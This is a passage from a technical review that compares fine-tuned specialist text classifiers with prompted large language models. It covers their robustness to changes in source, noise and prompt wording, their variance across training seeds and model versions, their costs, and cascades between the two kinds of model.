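In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) tested how well current models label texts as joy, sadness, anger or fear, using ten social-media datasets in five languages. They fine-tuned two small multilingual encoders on each dataset separately and tested every resulting model on the other datasets too. The earlier training data for one encoder, XLM-EMO, already included two of the datasets, so its results cover only eight.

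The table gives average macro-F1 in percent. Jev and GPT-6 Luna had no examples.

| | Ten datasets, tabularisai encoder | Eight datasets, XLM-EMO encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained on the tested dataset | 71.7 | 69.0 |
| Jev | 70.8 | 67.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 70.6 | 68.0 |
| Encoder trained on a different dataset | 55.3 | 59.6 |
| Public encoder without further training | 52.5 | 61.6 |

The fine-tuned specialist models had almost no lead over the prompted models on the kind of data they were trained on, and they lost 9 to 16 points on other datasets. Further training on a poorly matched dataset made XLM-EMO slightly worse than its public version.

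The figures for encoders trained elsewhere are averages over all the other training sets, some of which were poor matches. Even when Piccolo and colleagues used the test scores to pick the best training set for each test set, Jev beat one encoder by an average of 7.1 points and the other by 4.8.

These averages are a poor guide to results on any single new dataset. On GoEmotions, a large set of Reddit posts, the encoder trained on that dataset scored 77.8 and GPT-6 Luna scored 56.3. On BRIGHTER, a German dataset with only 1,388 training texts, GPT-6 Luna scored 85.4 and the encoder trained on those texts scored 71.2. Piccolo and colleagues estimate that on another dataset, an encoder trained on it could plausibly score anywhere from 24 points above GPT-6 Luna to 21 points below.

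Labelling conventions probably explain part of this. In GoEmotions, "joy" combines many positive emotions, and Jev classified 23% of the joy texts as anger or sadness, compared with 8% for the encoder trained on the dataset. The best training set for a test was often the same collection in another language, which also suggests similar sources and labelling rules matter more than a shared language.

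The encoders' confidence was also less reliable on unfamiliar datasets. The average gap between their confidence and their accuracy rose from about 13 points to between 20 and 23. Jev's gap was about 10 points.

### Training on several sources

Task training can also improve a model's performance on new sources. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) trained an LLM on several hate-speech datasets, leaving out the one used for testing. On a misogyny detection test, the LLM scored 59.8 with prompting alone and 78.4 after training on the other datasets. Adding the missing dataset raised the score only to 81.0. Results on other datasets were also generally better than with prompting, so a model seems to learn something about hate speech from varied training examples beyond the patterns specific to one dataset.

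An LLM can also help a specialist model adapt to a new source of text. In *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026), a prompted Llama 3 labelled hate-speech texts from a new source, and a BERT model already trained on an older source was then trained further on those labels. This substantially improved BERT's performance on the new source without human labels from it.

### Reports from a second hospital

Medical text is full of abbreviations and specialist terms, and an error can delay treatment. *Impact of hospital-specific domain adaptation on BERT-based models to classify neuroradiology reports* (Agarwal, Wood and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell normal brain scan reports from abnormal ones at two London hospitals. The researchers trained several BERT-type models on 2,179 labelled reports from King's College Hospital. They also tested six LLMs, giving each six worked examples in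 the prompt. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on normal and abnormal reports.

| | King's College Hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-type specialists (average) | 97.0% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3.0 70B, the best LLM | 97.1% | 94.0% |

The specialists lost slightly less accuracy than the LLM, but the second hospital's test set had only 283 reports, so their lead there amounts to roughly four reports. Before fine-tuning, the specialists had also been trained to fill in missing words in unlabelled reports from both hospitals, whereas Agarwal and colleagues had refined the LLMs' prompt only on reports from King's.

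Specialist models clearly outperformed large language models in Yuan, Yoon and colleagues (2025), *Transformers and large language models are efficient feature extractors*. The task was to identify the type of infection from a doctor's short note on why a patient needed antibiotics, such as "UTI" or "chest infection". The researchers trained models on 4,000 distinct notes from hospitals in Oxford and tested them there and at a hospital in Banbury, about 30 miles away.

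| | F1 in Oxford | F1 in Banbury |
|---|---|---|
| Bio+Clinical BERT, fine-tuned | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4, prompted without examples | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The Banbury notes seem to have been easier, since nearly every model did better on them. The test therefore shows that the specialist model could work on notes from a second hospital, but not that it would work after a difficult change of source. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 was nearly as good as the specialist, so GPT-4 probably scored lower because it wasn't trained on the task.

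Sorin, Collins and Korfiatis, in *Large Language Model Sensitivity to Data Perturbations in Radiology Report Classification*, added artificial noise to professional text. They gave two versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash 2,200 chest scan reports, half of which described a blood clot in the lungs, and asked whether each report described one. The table gives accuracy at the highest level of each kind of noise.

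| | No noise | 120 characters removed | 64 symbols inserted | 50 words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-001 | 96.7% | 93.7% | 95.8% | 93.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-002 | 98.4% | 97.5% | 98.1% | 97.5% |

Shuffling words doubled the older version's errors, from about 73 reports without noise to 150, even though the drops look small. It raised the newer version's errors from about 35 to 55.

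Sorin and colleagues didn't test a fine-tuned specialist model, so their results can't show whether specialists or large language models are more robust. A BERT model trained on such reports might have lost 10 points or none. Results from other studies can't replace that comparison, because the effect of removing 120 characters depends on how long the reports are and how often they repeat the diagnosis.

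### Clinical-trial statements from 25 teams

A research group that compares two kinds of model may be better at setting up one of them. A competition with many teams reduces this problem. *SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) describes one in which 25 teams submitted systems with accompanying papers. Each system had to decide whether a statement followed from a breast cancer trial report or contradicted it.

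The test had 500 original statements and 5,000 altered ones. ChatGPT produced most of the alterations, and people corrected its mistakes. For example, "lasts a total of 14 days" became "lasts 2 weeks", which keeps the correct label, or "lasts a total of 3 hours", which changes it. Other alterations reworded the statement or added a medical definition.

The organisers used two measures of robustness:

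- Consistency is the share of label-preserving alterations on which the system keeps its answer. It equals 1 minus the flip rate.
- Faithfulness is the share of label-changing alterations on which the system changes its answer. It counts only statements whose original version the system classified correctly.

Faithfulness exposes a system that always gives the same answer, which would score 0.

Jullien and colleagues report that generative systems, which write their answers, beat discriminative ones, which use a classification layer. The average lead was 0.025 in F1 on the original statements, 0.15 in faithfulness and 0.037 in consistency. But the generative group included small T5 models as well as GPT-4, and it mixed prompted systems with fine-tuned ones. Grouping the organisers' results by size and training gives a different picture:

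| Group | Systems | F1 | Faithfulness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted LLMs | 7 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Fine-tuned LLMs | 7 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| DeBERTa specialists | 4 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Other specialists (BERT, BioLinkBERT, BART) | 3 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Small T5 models | 4 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

DeBERTa was slightly more consistent than the LLMs and slightly less faithful. The difference in faithfulness fits the prediction that LLMs are better at detecting small edits that change the label, but it is only 0.06. The gap between generative and discriminative systems is much larger, although removing one BART model with a faithfulness of 0.03 would roughly halve it.

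The grouping above also reclassifies one system. The organisers list it as a group of RoBERTa models, but its creators' paper, *SEME at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Aguiar, Zweigenbaum and Naderi, 2024), reports the same three scores for a prompted Flan-T5-large.

Differences between teams were larger than those between LLMs and DeBERTa. Two systems that used Gemini Pro had faithfulness scores of 0.83 and 0.59. Some teams trained their models on altered statements like those in the test, which probably helped more on this test than it would on unexpected changes.

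### Restyled news

Fake-news detectors can learn to recognise a sensational style instead of false content. *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (Wu, Guo and Hooi, 2023) tested detectors on articles that an LLM had restyled so that real news read like a tabloid and fake news like a mainstream outlet. The table gives macro-F1 in percent before and after restyling. The LLMs had no examples in their prompts.

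| Dataset | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact (politics) | 87.4 → 76.2 | 69.6 → 42.1 | 63.2 → 33.2 |
| GossipCop (celebrities) | 74.1 → 71.0 | 56.3 → 39.6 | 53.5 → 25.8 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 82.1 → 52.5 | 80.0 → 59.6 | 71.0 → 32.6 |

On politics and celebrities, the specialist started with higher scores, and its scores fell less. On LUN, it lost 30 points and fell below GPT-3.5. Prompting therefore didn't protect these older LLMs from judging by style. Llama 2's score of 25.8 is lower than the 33.3 it would get by giving every article the same label, so it must have often mistaken real news for fake and vice versa.

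Restyling could also change the correct label if a tabloid version of a true story added false claims, though Wu and colleagues report that the rewriting generally preserved the content. The PolitiFact figures are less precise than the others because that test set has only 90 articles.

Wu and colleagues then trained RoBERTa to give the same answer to an article and its restyled copies. Its score rose from 52.5 to 85.6 on the restyled LUN articles, and it also rose on the originals. The training also used an LLM's reasons for calling articles fake, but without the restyled copies the score on the restyled articles was only 53.3, so most of the gain came from the copies.

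### What changes between sources, and what an LLM has already seen

A new source usually differs from the old one in topic, style, length and mix of labels, and its annotators may follow different rules. In both studies of a second hospital, the same experts labelled the texts from both hospitals, and the specialist models did well. The emotion datasets came from different groups with different guidelines, and the specialist models lost many points. This suggests that changed labelling rules cause much of the loss, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it. Having the same annotators label several sources under one set of rules would separate the effect of new text from the effect of new rules.

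Contamination is another problem with the LLMs' results. An LLM may have seen a public test set, including its labels, during training, so its score on a supposedly new source could come partly from memory. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this risk for BOSS, and Piccolo and colleagues don't know what data their prompted models were trained on.

Contamination could easily explain text-davinci-003's 2-point lead over the specialist on film reviews, but it would have to be extensive to explain the lead on BOSS's tweets, where the LLM scored 66.9% and the specialist 49.9%. For a rough estimate, suppose the LLM were no better than the specialist on unseen tweets but always right on those it had memorised. It would need to have memorised about 34% of the tweets to score 66.9%, because 49.9 + 0.34 × 50.1 = 66.9. On film reviews, memorising 8% would be enough.

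Private hospital records are much less likely than public texts to be in an LLM's training data. Another way to guard against testing an LLM on its training data is to use texts published after that data ends, although a model that can search the web might still find the answers.

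## Variation from the prompt, the model version and the training run

A prompted LLM has two inputs, the text to classify and the instruction. The shop's instruction could be "Choose the department that should handle this complaint" or "Which team does this message belong to?", and the same complaint could get a different label with each. Most comparisons of LLMs with specialists use only one instruction, so they can't show how much the result depends on its wording. A specialist has no instruction, but its answers depend on the random seed used in training, which is as arbitrary a choice as the wording of an instruction.

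### Three prompts on the same test

Chen and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 with three prompts per dataset, so their results show some of the variation between prompts. They chose the three best-performing prompts from a larger collection, and results would probably vary more across untested prompts. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of accuracy (in percent) over the three prompts, which contained no examples, before and after a rule changed a number in each pair.

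| Dataset | Original pairs | After the number changed |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 68.1 ± 1.4 | 51.6 ± 13.2 |
| SNLI | 63.9 ± 2.5 | 73.8 ± 22.8 |
| Quora duplicates | 79.9 ± 1.4 | 73.2 ± 19.8 |

GPT-3.5 scored almost the same with each of the three prompts on the original pairs, but its scores varied widely on the changed ones. The lowest of three numbers with standard deviation s is at least s/√3 below their mean, and the highest is at least s/√3 above it, so on the changed MNLI pairs the worst prompt scored no more than about 44% and the best at least 59%. The four specialists in the study scored between 48.5% and 53.7% on those pairs, so GPT-3.5 beat all of them with its best prompt and lost to all of them with its worst. A developer who compared those two prompts only on ordinary text would have had little reason to prefer either.

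The prompt mattered much less on film reviews. Without examples, the standard deviation was about 1 point or less under every rule.

### Answers outside the label set

Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to label the film reviews "positive" or "negative", but it often answered "neutral", which counted as an error and which a specialist model with only two labels can't answer. As they added examples to the prompt, neutral answers became more common, and accuracy on the original reviews fell from about 92% without examples to about 86% with three. They suspect that OpenAI had trained the model on sentiment data with three labels.

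One remedy is to restrict the output to valid labels, for example by reading the answer probabilities. This helped Qwen3.6-27B a lot on customer intents, mostly by recovering correct answers that it had formatted wrongly. The gain on neutral reviews would be smaller, because the model would have to choose positive or negative and would sometimes choose wrongly. A forced choice also hides that the model was undecided, which a shop might want to know before acting on the label. Chen and colleagues didn't test this remedy.

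### Searching for the worst instruction

A single instruction serves every text, so one bad edit to it can affect results across a whole dataset. To measure how large this effect can be, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, applied search programs built to attack individual texts to the instruction instead, keeping the edits that lowered accuracy most across a sample of the dataset. Over 13 datasets, replacing words in the instruction lowered the models' scores by an average of about a third of their original value, and altering characters lowered them by about a fifth.

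The average relative drop over all attacks varied widely between models, from 69% for Vicuna, an early open LLM, to 18% for ChatGPT and 8% for GPT-4. GPT-4 was tested only on instructions that the programs had found by attacking ChatGPT, so it was probably less robust than its figure suggests.

These results are worst cases. A shop writes its instruction once and can proofread it, and misspellings in customers' complaints don't change it. The results are more relevant to products where each user writes their own instruction.

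*PromptRobust* used the relative drop, which has a flaw that Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, tried to fix. A fall in score from 0.8 to 0.1 is a relative drop of 87.5%, but the reverse is a gain of 700%, and a rise from 0 has no defined value. This matters for single texts, where the original answer scores either 0 or 1. They proposed Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions, divided here by π so that it runs from −1 to 1:

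h = (2/π) × (arcsin √p′ − arcsin √p)

Here p is the score on the original text and p′ is the average score on its altered versions. If a model correctly labels a complaint and three of its four misspelled versions, h is −1/3. If it gets a second complaint wrong but one of that complaint's four misspelled versions right, h is +1/3. The average h is 0, even though the model changed its answer on both complaints. The average absolute value of h is 1/3.

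Ackerman and colleagues altered the texts and kept the instruction fixed. In one task, detecting abuse aimed at groups such as religions, Llama 3 70B's accuracy fell from 80% to 79% on the altered statements. The average h was −0.01, but the average of its absolute values was 0.07, so most of the changes cancelled out. For IBM's Granite-Chat, the figures were −0.04 and 0.18.

### The changes in Brittlebench

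*Brittlebench*, which researchers at Meta and EPFL first posted in March 2026 and revised in October, covers newer models and more parts of the prompt. It applies four groups of changes:

- Word-level changes: typos, missing function words, extra spaces, and words split or joined.
- Padding: five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks before and after the prompt.
- Augmentation: a persona for the model, an emotional phrase or an added explanatory paraphrase.
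- Paraphrasing: GPT-4o rewrites the question with different words, different grammar or both.

Typos and paraphrases change the question, so in classification they would correspond to changes in the complaint. Padding and personas are closer to changes in the instruction. *Brittlebench* uses "prompt sensitivity" for the effect of all four, so the term covers more than the effect of rewording an instruction.

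The next table shows the accuracy drop in points under the most harmful change in each group, averaged over six multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. The prompts contained no examples.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
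| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level changes hurt every model by similar amounts, but these changes were severe, with typos in about half of the words. The effect of padding varied much more between models. Putting quotation marks around the prompt halved Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy but lowered that of the two commercial models by less than 2 points. Paraphrasing did little harm to models other than GPT-5, possibly because the paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote, were easier to read than the originals.

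A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. A study that compares several LLMs using one prompt could therefore easily have found a different model to be best using another prompt.

Some of the drops in accuracy may come from unreadable answers, because the models had to put the letter of their answer inside a tag for a program to extract. In the main results, typos, missing function words and extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 4.3 to 6.5 points. In a separate analysis that left out unreadable answers, the same three changes lowered it by 2.8 points, from 92.0% to 89.2%. The second analysis also seems to give more weight to the larger tests, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to unreadable answers.

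### How Brittlebench divides the variance

*Brittlebench* also estimates how much of a model's variation comes from the changes and how much from some questions being harder than others. Each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The variance of these scores has two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The first part, the variance between questions, is large when the model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong. The second part, the variance within questions, is large when the model gets the same question right in some versions and wrong in others. If the model answers a question correctly in a share p of its versions, the variance within that question is p(1 − p), which is 0 if the model is always right or always wrong and 0.25 if it is right in half the versions. The brittleness score is the second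 part divided by the total variance.

Suppose two models each answer ten questions in many versions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in every version | 8 questions | 9 questions |
| Right in half of the versions | 1 question | 1 question |
| Wrong in every version | 1 question | 0 questions |
| Average accuracy | 85% | 95% |
| Variance between questions | 0.1025 | 0.0225 |
| Average variance within a question | 0.025 | 0.025 |
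| Brittleness score | 20% | 53% |

Both models are unstable on exactly one question, but B has the higher brittleness score because it gets no question wrong every time. The score therefore measures what kind of errors a model makes rather than how many answers a change would affect.

The changes accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open models, and large ones did no better than small ones. For Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, the share was lower but above a quarter. The researchers ran each version once, so their brittleness score also includes any variation in a model's answers to identical prompts. These shares are therefore upper limits.

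Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step made it slightly more robust to the word-level changes, which lowered its accuracy by 2.4 points instead of 2.8. Reasoning also raised its accuracy on unaltered questions by a point.

*Brittlebench* shows that recent LLMs are still sensitive to the form of a prompt, but it does not test fine-tuned specialist models or ordinary text classification. The effects might be smaller in a classification task with four well-separated labels.

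### Being right every time

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested whether current models can answer easy questions correctly every time. The benchmark has 136 families of four closely related questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They ran each question six times and estimated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four runs each, or 16 correct answers in all.

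The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they got all 16 answers right for 86% of the families. If errors fell at random, that figure would be about 60% (0.969^16), so the errors must cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every run, and the other half from questions it got right on some runs and wrong on others.

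About 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading an image, which a text classifier doesn't do. On families without images, the nine best models got all 16 answers right in 83% to 97% of cases. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that had made some model fail, so error rates on ordinary complaints should be lower.

The strict score would overstate the problem for a shop that classifies each complaint once, because accuracy on a single try matters more there. The score is more relevant when customers resend a complaint in slightly different words and both copies must reach the same department. A specialist model with fixed weights normally gives identical text the same label, but it could still label the two wordings differently.

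### Remedies on the prompt side

Adding examples to the prompt is the simplest remedy, but the evidence on it is mixed. In *PromptRobust*, attacks on the instruction lowered the models' scores by about 33% without examples and 21% with three. Chen and colleagues found that three examples reduced the standard deviation between prompts from 20 points to 8 on restaurant reviews with added opinions. On unaltered MNLI pairs, however, the standard deviation rose from about half a point to nearly 6.

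Including examples in the prompt doesn't reliably make newer models more robust. In *Brittlebench*, typos lowered Qwen 3 32B's accuracy by 7.5 points without examples and 18.3 points with them, while adding examples reduced Llama 3.3 70B's drop from 7.5 to 6.2 points. Quotation marks around the prompt also hurt Qwen 3 8B's performance more when it had examples.

Researchers can average over prompts by reporting the mean and spread of results across several prompts, which makes a comparison with a specialist model fairer but doesn't improve any answers. Developers can also classify each text with several prompts and take the majority label. If three prompts were each right 80% of the time and made errors independently, the majority label would be right about 90% of the time. Real prompts share many errors because they run on the same model, so the gain would be smaller, and each text would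 need three calls.

In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) at Imperial College London compared voting with other remedies. They used Llama 3 8B and the smaller Flan-T5 Large on three classification tasks, including film-review sentiment. A search program damaged the instruction by changing letters or replacing words, but left the label names unchanged. The table shows the average relative drop in accuracy.

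| Remedy | Letters changed | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 17.4% |
| Majority vote over versions of the instruction | 3.7% | 13.0% |
| The LLM corrects the instruction first | 1.6% | 13.0% |
| An LLM fine-tuned for this corrects it repeatedly | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| Replacing words to make the instruction more predictable | 11.0% | 18.2% |

Correction by the LLM removed 79% of the damage from changed letters but only 25% of the damage from replaced words, probably because a misspelled word is visibly wrong, while a correctly spelled replacement may look intended. Across both kinds of change, correction by the LLM removed 42% of the damage, voting removed 33%, and repeated correction by the fine-tuned model removed 59%. Perplexity smoothing, the last method in the table, increased the damage.

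None of this repairs the complaint itself, and a developer who uses one fixed instruction could proofread that instruction. That developer would benefit more from testing several prompts on both ordinary and altered texts, because Chen and colleagues' three prompts differed clearly only on the altered ones.

### Training runs that differ only by chance

Fine-tuned specialist models also vary between training runs. The random seed sets the starting weights of the classification layer and the order of the training examples, so each seed gives a different model.

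McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times with the same setup. The models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI pairs, but between 0% and 66.2% on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object. BERT's 0% on these pairs in the original HANS study was therefore one of many possible results, and a single training run is weak evidence of how BERT generally handles them.

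The 100 models were fairly consistent on five of the six main HANS categories. On the sixth, where the second sentence uses only words from the first but doesn't follow from it, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. No seed produced a model that was good at these pairs, so reliance on word overlap remains a weakness of BERT trained on MNLI.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can produce many models that fit the training data equally well, some of which use the overlap rule while others use grammar. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the two kinds of model lie in separate basins, which are regions of possible weights where the loss is low.

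Even on familiar data, the models agreed less often than expected from their scores. On average, any two of the 100 models gave different labels to 6.9% of the MNLI sentence pairs. Khan and Misri's four routing models were not unusual in disagreeing on 9.5% of tickets.

Larger specialist models can vary more between training runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 training runs for each of two sizes of BERT on the paraphrase test MRPC. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.8 points for the base model and 2.2 for the large one. A gap of 2 or 3 points between single runs of two large specialists on a small dataset like this could easily be due to the random seed.

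Choosing the seed that scores best on data similar to the training data may not help. For BERT-base, the 15% of runs with the highest validation scores scored only 0.09 points above average on the test set. A developer who cares about unusual texts would have to compare the runs on such texts, and it is sensible to choose a prompt the same way. Small specialist models take little compute to train, so it is often practical to train several and compare them.

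These results also show a weakness in comparisons that test a large language model with one prompt and a fine-tuned model from one training run. If both models' scores on the altered texts vary by tens of points, as those of GPT-3.5 and BERT did on some inference tests, repeating the study with another prompt and another seed could reverse its conclusion.

### When the model behind the name changes

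Once a developer has chosen a specialist, its weights stay the same until someone retrains it, whereas the provider of a hosted LLM can replace the model while people are using it. In the summer of 2026, Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help select questions for their benchmark. Before they evaluated the final version, Google retired that model and routed requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Although they work at Google, they left the older model out of their results.

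A shop that had built its classifier on Gemini 3.5 Flash would have started getting labels from a different model without changing its code. The new model might well be more accurate on average but still worse on particular texts. In the GPT-3.5 series, for instance, the chat version was much worse than text-davinci-003 at detecting changed numbers. A prompt tuned to the old model might also no longer be the best one.

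Some providers reduce the risk by offering dated versions, which should behave more stably until the provider withdraws them. *Brittlebench*, for example, tested the GPT-5 version of 7 August 2025. Anyone who runs an open LLM on their own computers can keep it unchanged indefinitely, as they can a specialist. But a specialist rented as an online service can change without notice. The risk depends on who controls the weights, not on the model's size or how it learned the task.

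## What the differences mean for a pipeline

In most systems, software acts on the label, another model trains on it, or a researcher counts it. The harm from a wrong label depends on how the label is used. The share of incoming text that is noisy largely determines which classifier produces fewer wrong labels.

### How much noise makes the LLM the better choice

Suppose the shop's specialist is right on 92% of clean complaints and 80% of noisy ones, while an LLM is right on 88% and 85%. If a share s of the complaints is noisy, their overall accuracies in percent are:

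specialist = 92 − 12s

LLM = 88 − 3s

The LLM is more accurate overall only if more than 4/9 of the complaints, about 44%, are noisy. If 20% are noisy, the specialist classifies 89.6% of complaints correctly and the LLM 87.4%, even though noise lowers the specialist's accuracy by four times as many points.

Brom and Weigang measured a real case of this kind in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026). They fine-tuned Laya, the small encoder-based decision model, on requests to a voice assistant and compared it with Jev, which had no training on the task. They then added typos to the requests, either alone or mixed with swapped words, missing accents and missing punctuation. The table gives accuracy in percent on 1,000 requests per language.

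| | Clean | Typos in 10% of words | Mixed noise, 10% | Mixed noise, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English: fine-tuned Laya | 97.3 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 91.6 |
| English: Jev | 96.1 | 94.7 | 94.8 | 94.3 |
| Portuguese: fine-tuned Laya | 97.3 | 94.4 | 93.9 | 93.0 |
| Portuguese: Jev | 95.0 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.4 |

By the same calculation, the break-even point for the heaviest noise is 31% of requests in English and 85% in Portuguese. With typos alone, Laya stayed slightly ahead, so Jev would not have been more accurate overall at any share of noisy requests. Many of these gaps between the models are about a point and could be due to chance. Retraining also moves the break-even point. When Brom and Weigang added noise to half of Laya's training examples, its accuracy under the 10% mixture rose by 1.6 points in Portuguese and 0.8 in English, with no loss on clean text.

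### Price, speed and the cost of a mistake

Valdes Gonzalez also measured running costs. At January 2026 prices, classifying a million short sentiment phrases cost $7.79 with BERT and $326.67 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 without examples. The LLM therefore costs about 0.03 cents more per text. If each wrong label costs the shop E dollars, the LLM is worth its price when:

E × (9s − 4) / 100 > 0.00032

The next table shows how this and other changes move the break-even point in the invented case.

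| Assumption | The LLM is the better choice above |
|---|---|
| All errors cost the same, and price doesn't matter | 44% noisy |
| Claude's price, and an error costs $1 | 45% |
| Claude's price, and an error costs 1 cent | 80% |
| Claude's price, and an error costs half a cent | Never |
| 5% of the LLM's answers arrive too late to use | 92% |
| Errors on noisy complaints cost twice as much | 29% |

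A misrouted complaint takes several minutes of someone's time, so the shop can almost ignore the price of the LLM. The price matters more to a company that filters billions of posts and loses very little from each mistake.

These prices also exclude the cost of labeling the specialist's training data. If 2,000 labels cost 25 cents each, the shop spends $500 up front and has to process about 1.6 million complaints to recover it through the lower running cost. BERT's figure is based on a server that is always busy, which a small shop's wouldn't be.

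Newer models haven't changed the cost gap much. In Rafe and Das, routing a thousand requests among 150 intents cost 29 cents with Gemma-4-31B. Their fine-tuned DeBERTa took 58 milliseconds per request on a GPU priced at 48 cents an hour, or less than a cent per thousand requests.

Speed matters mainly when something is waiting for the answer. In Valdes Gonzalez's test on short phrases, about 5% of Claude's replies took longer than two seconds. If a chat system timed out at two seconds and counted late replies as errors, the accuracy of the LLM in the example would fall to 83.6% on clean complaints and 80.8% on noisy ones, which is where the 92% in the table comes from. But specialists aren't always faster. On long film reviews, BERT running on two ordinary processor cores took a median of 480 milliseconds, compared with 345 for GPT-4o.

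Energy use can differ far more than price. In *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, Zschache and Hartwig (2025) tested models on sorting public submissions about a German nuclear waste site into 14 topics. The most accurate model was a simple linear classifier on top of a small pretrained encoder, trained on 189 submissions. It used significantly less energy than any of the LLMs, which were given no examples. Across all models, energy use for the same job varied by a factor of more than a million. The LLMs were from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones might match the classifier's accuracy, but they would probably still use more energy.

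Some errors are also more serious than others. Suppose a missed safety complaint has a weight of 10 and any other error has a weight of 1. If missed safety complaints make up a quarter of the specialist's errors and a tenth of the LLM's, the average error has a weight of 3.25 for the specialist and 1.9 for the LLM. Per hundred clean complaints, the specialist's 8 errors then have a total weight of 26, and the LLM's 12 errors about 23. The LLM would be the better choice even without noise, although it is less accurate.

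### Passing doubtful cases to an LLM

The shop doesn't have to choose one model for every complaint. In a cascade, the specialist answers when its highest probability is above a threshold and otherwise passes the complaint to the LLM. Rafe and Das show that the gain over the specialist alone is:

gain = share passed on × (LLM's accuracy on those cases − specialist's accuracy on them)

Suppose the specialist sends a fifth of the noisy complaints to the LLM. If its confidence is informative, these are the hard ones, on which the specialist might be right 40% of the time and the LLM 70%. The gain is 0.2 × 30 = 6 points, which raises accuracy on noisy complaints from 80% to 86%, slightly above the LLM's own 85%. If its confidence is uninformative, the fifth it sends is random, and the gain is 0.2 × 5 = 1 point.

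On clean text, cascades can save a lot of money. Rafe and Das used a small decision model that had seen the 150 intents in training. It passed 30% of requests to Gemma-4-31B, and together they matched Gemma's accuracy at 37% of its cost. On business workflow decisions, where small models were less accurate, the cascades passed 39% to 100% of decisions to Gemma and gained at most 0.8 points over Gemma alone. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) reports cost savings of 49% to 81% from cascades of small and large LLMs that score students' work. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) adds a last stage in which the large model can leave a case to a person instead of answering.

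### Does noise lower a specialist's confidence?

A cascade helps with noisy text only if the specialist becomes less confident when noise makes it wrong. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that 90 of every 100 answers with a probability of 90% are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

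calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in bin) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

In *UAT-LITE* (2026), swapping 5% of the characters lowered a BERT sentiment classifier's accuracy from 92.0% to 81.6% and raised its calibration error from 6.2 to 13.3 points. If BERT was overconfident throughout, as fine-tuned models often are, its average confidence fell by only about 3 points, from 98% to 95%, while its accuracy fell by about 10. A variant of BERT designed for better calibration did no better on the noisy text.

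*Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that altering characters lowered reading comprehension models' confidence more than altering words or paraphrasing did. Typos are therefore probably easier for a cascade to catch than unusual wording.

Brom and Weigang chose each threshold on clean requests so that at least 95% of the accepted answers would be right, repeated this with 1,000 different samples, and then applied the thresholds to requests with the 10% mixture of noise. For fine-tuned Laya, accuracy among the accepted answers fell below 95% in at least 97% of the repetitions. For Jev, this happened in 15% of the repetitions in Portuguese and 75% in English.

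Those rates overstate the problem. Laya was right on 97.3% of clean requests, so a threshold set for 95% accuracy could accept nearly all of them. Its accuracy on noisy requests was 93.9%, only about a point below the target, but enough to miss it almost every time. Jev's accuracy on clean Portuguese was close to 95%, so it needed a stricter threshold, which gave it more margin on noisy text. The experiment shows that a threshold set on clean text is unreliable on noisy text for both kinds of model, but it is weak evidence that Jev's confidence is better.

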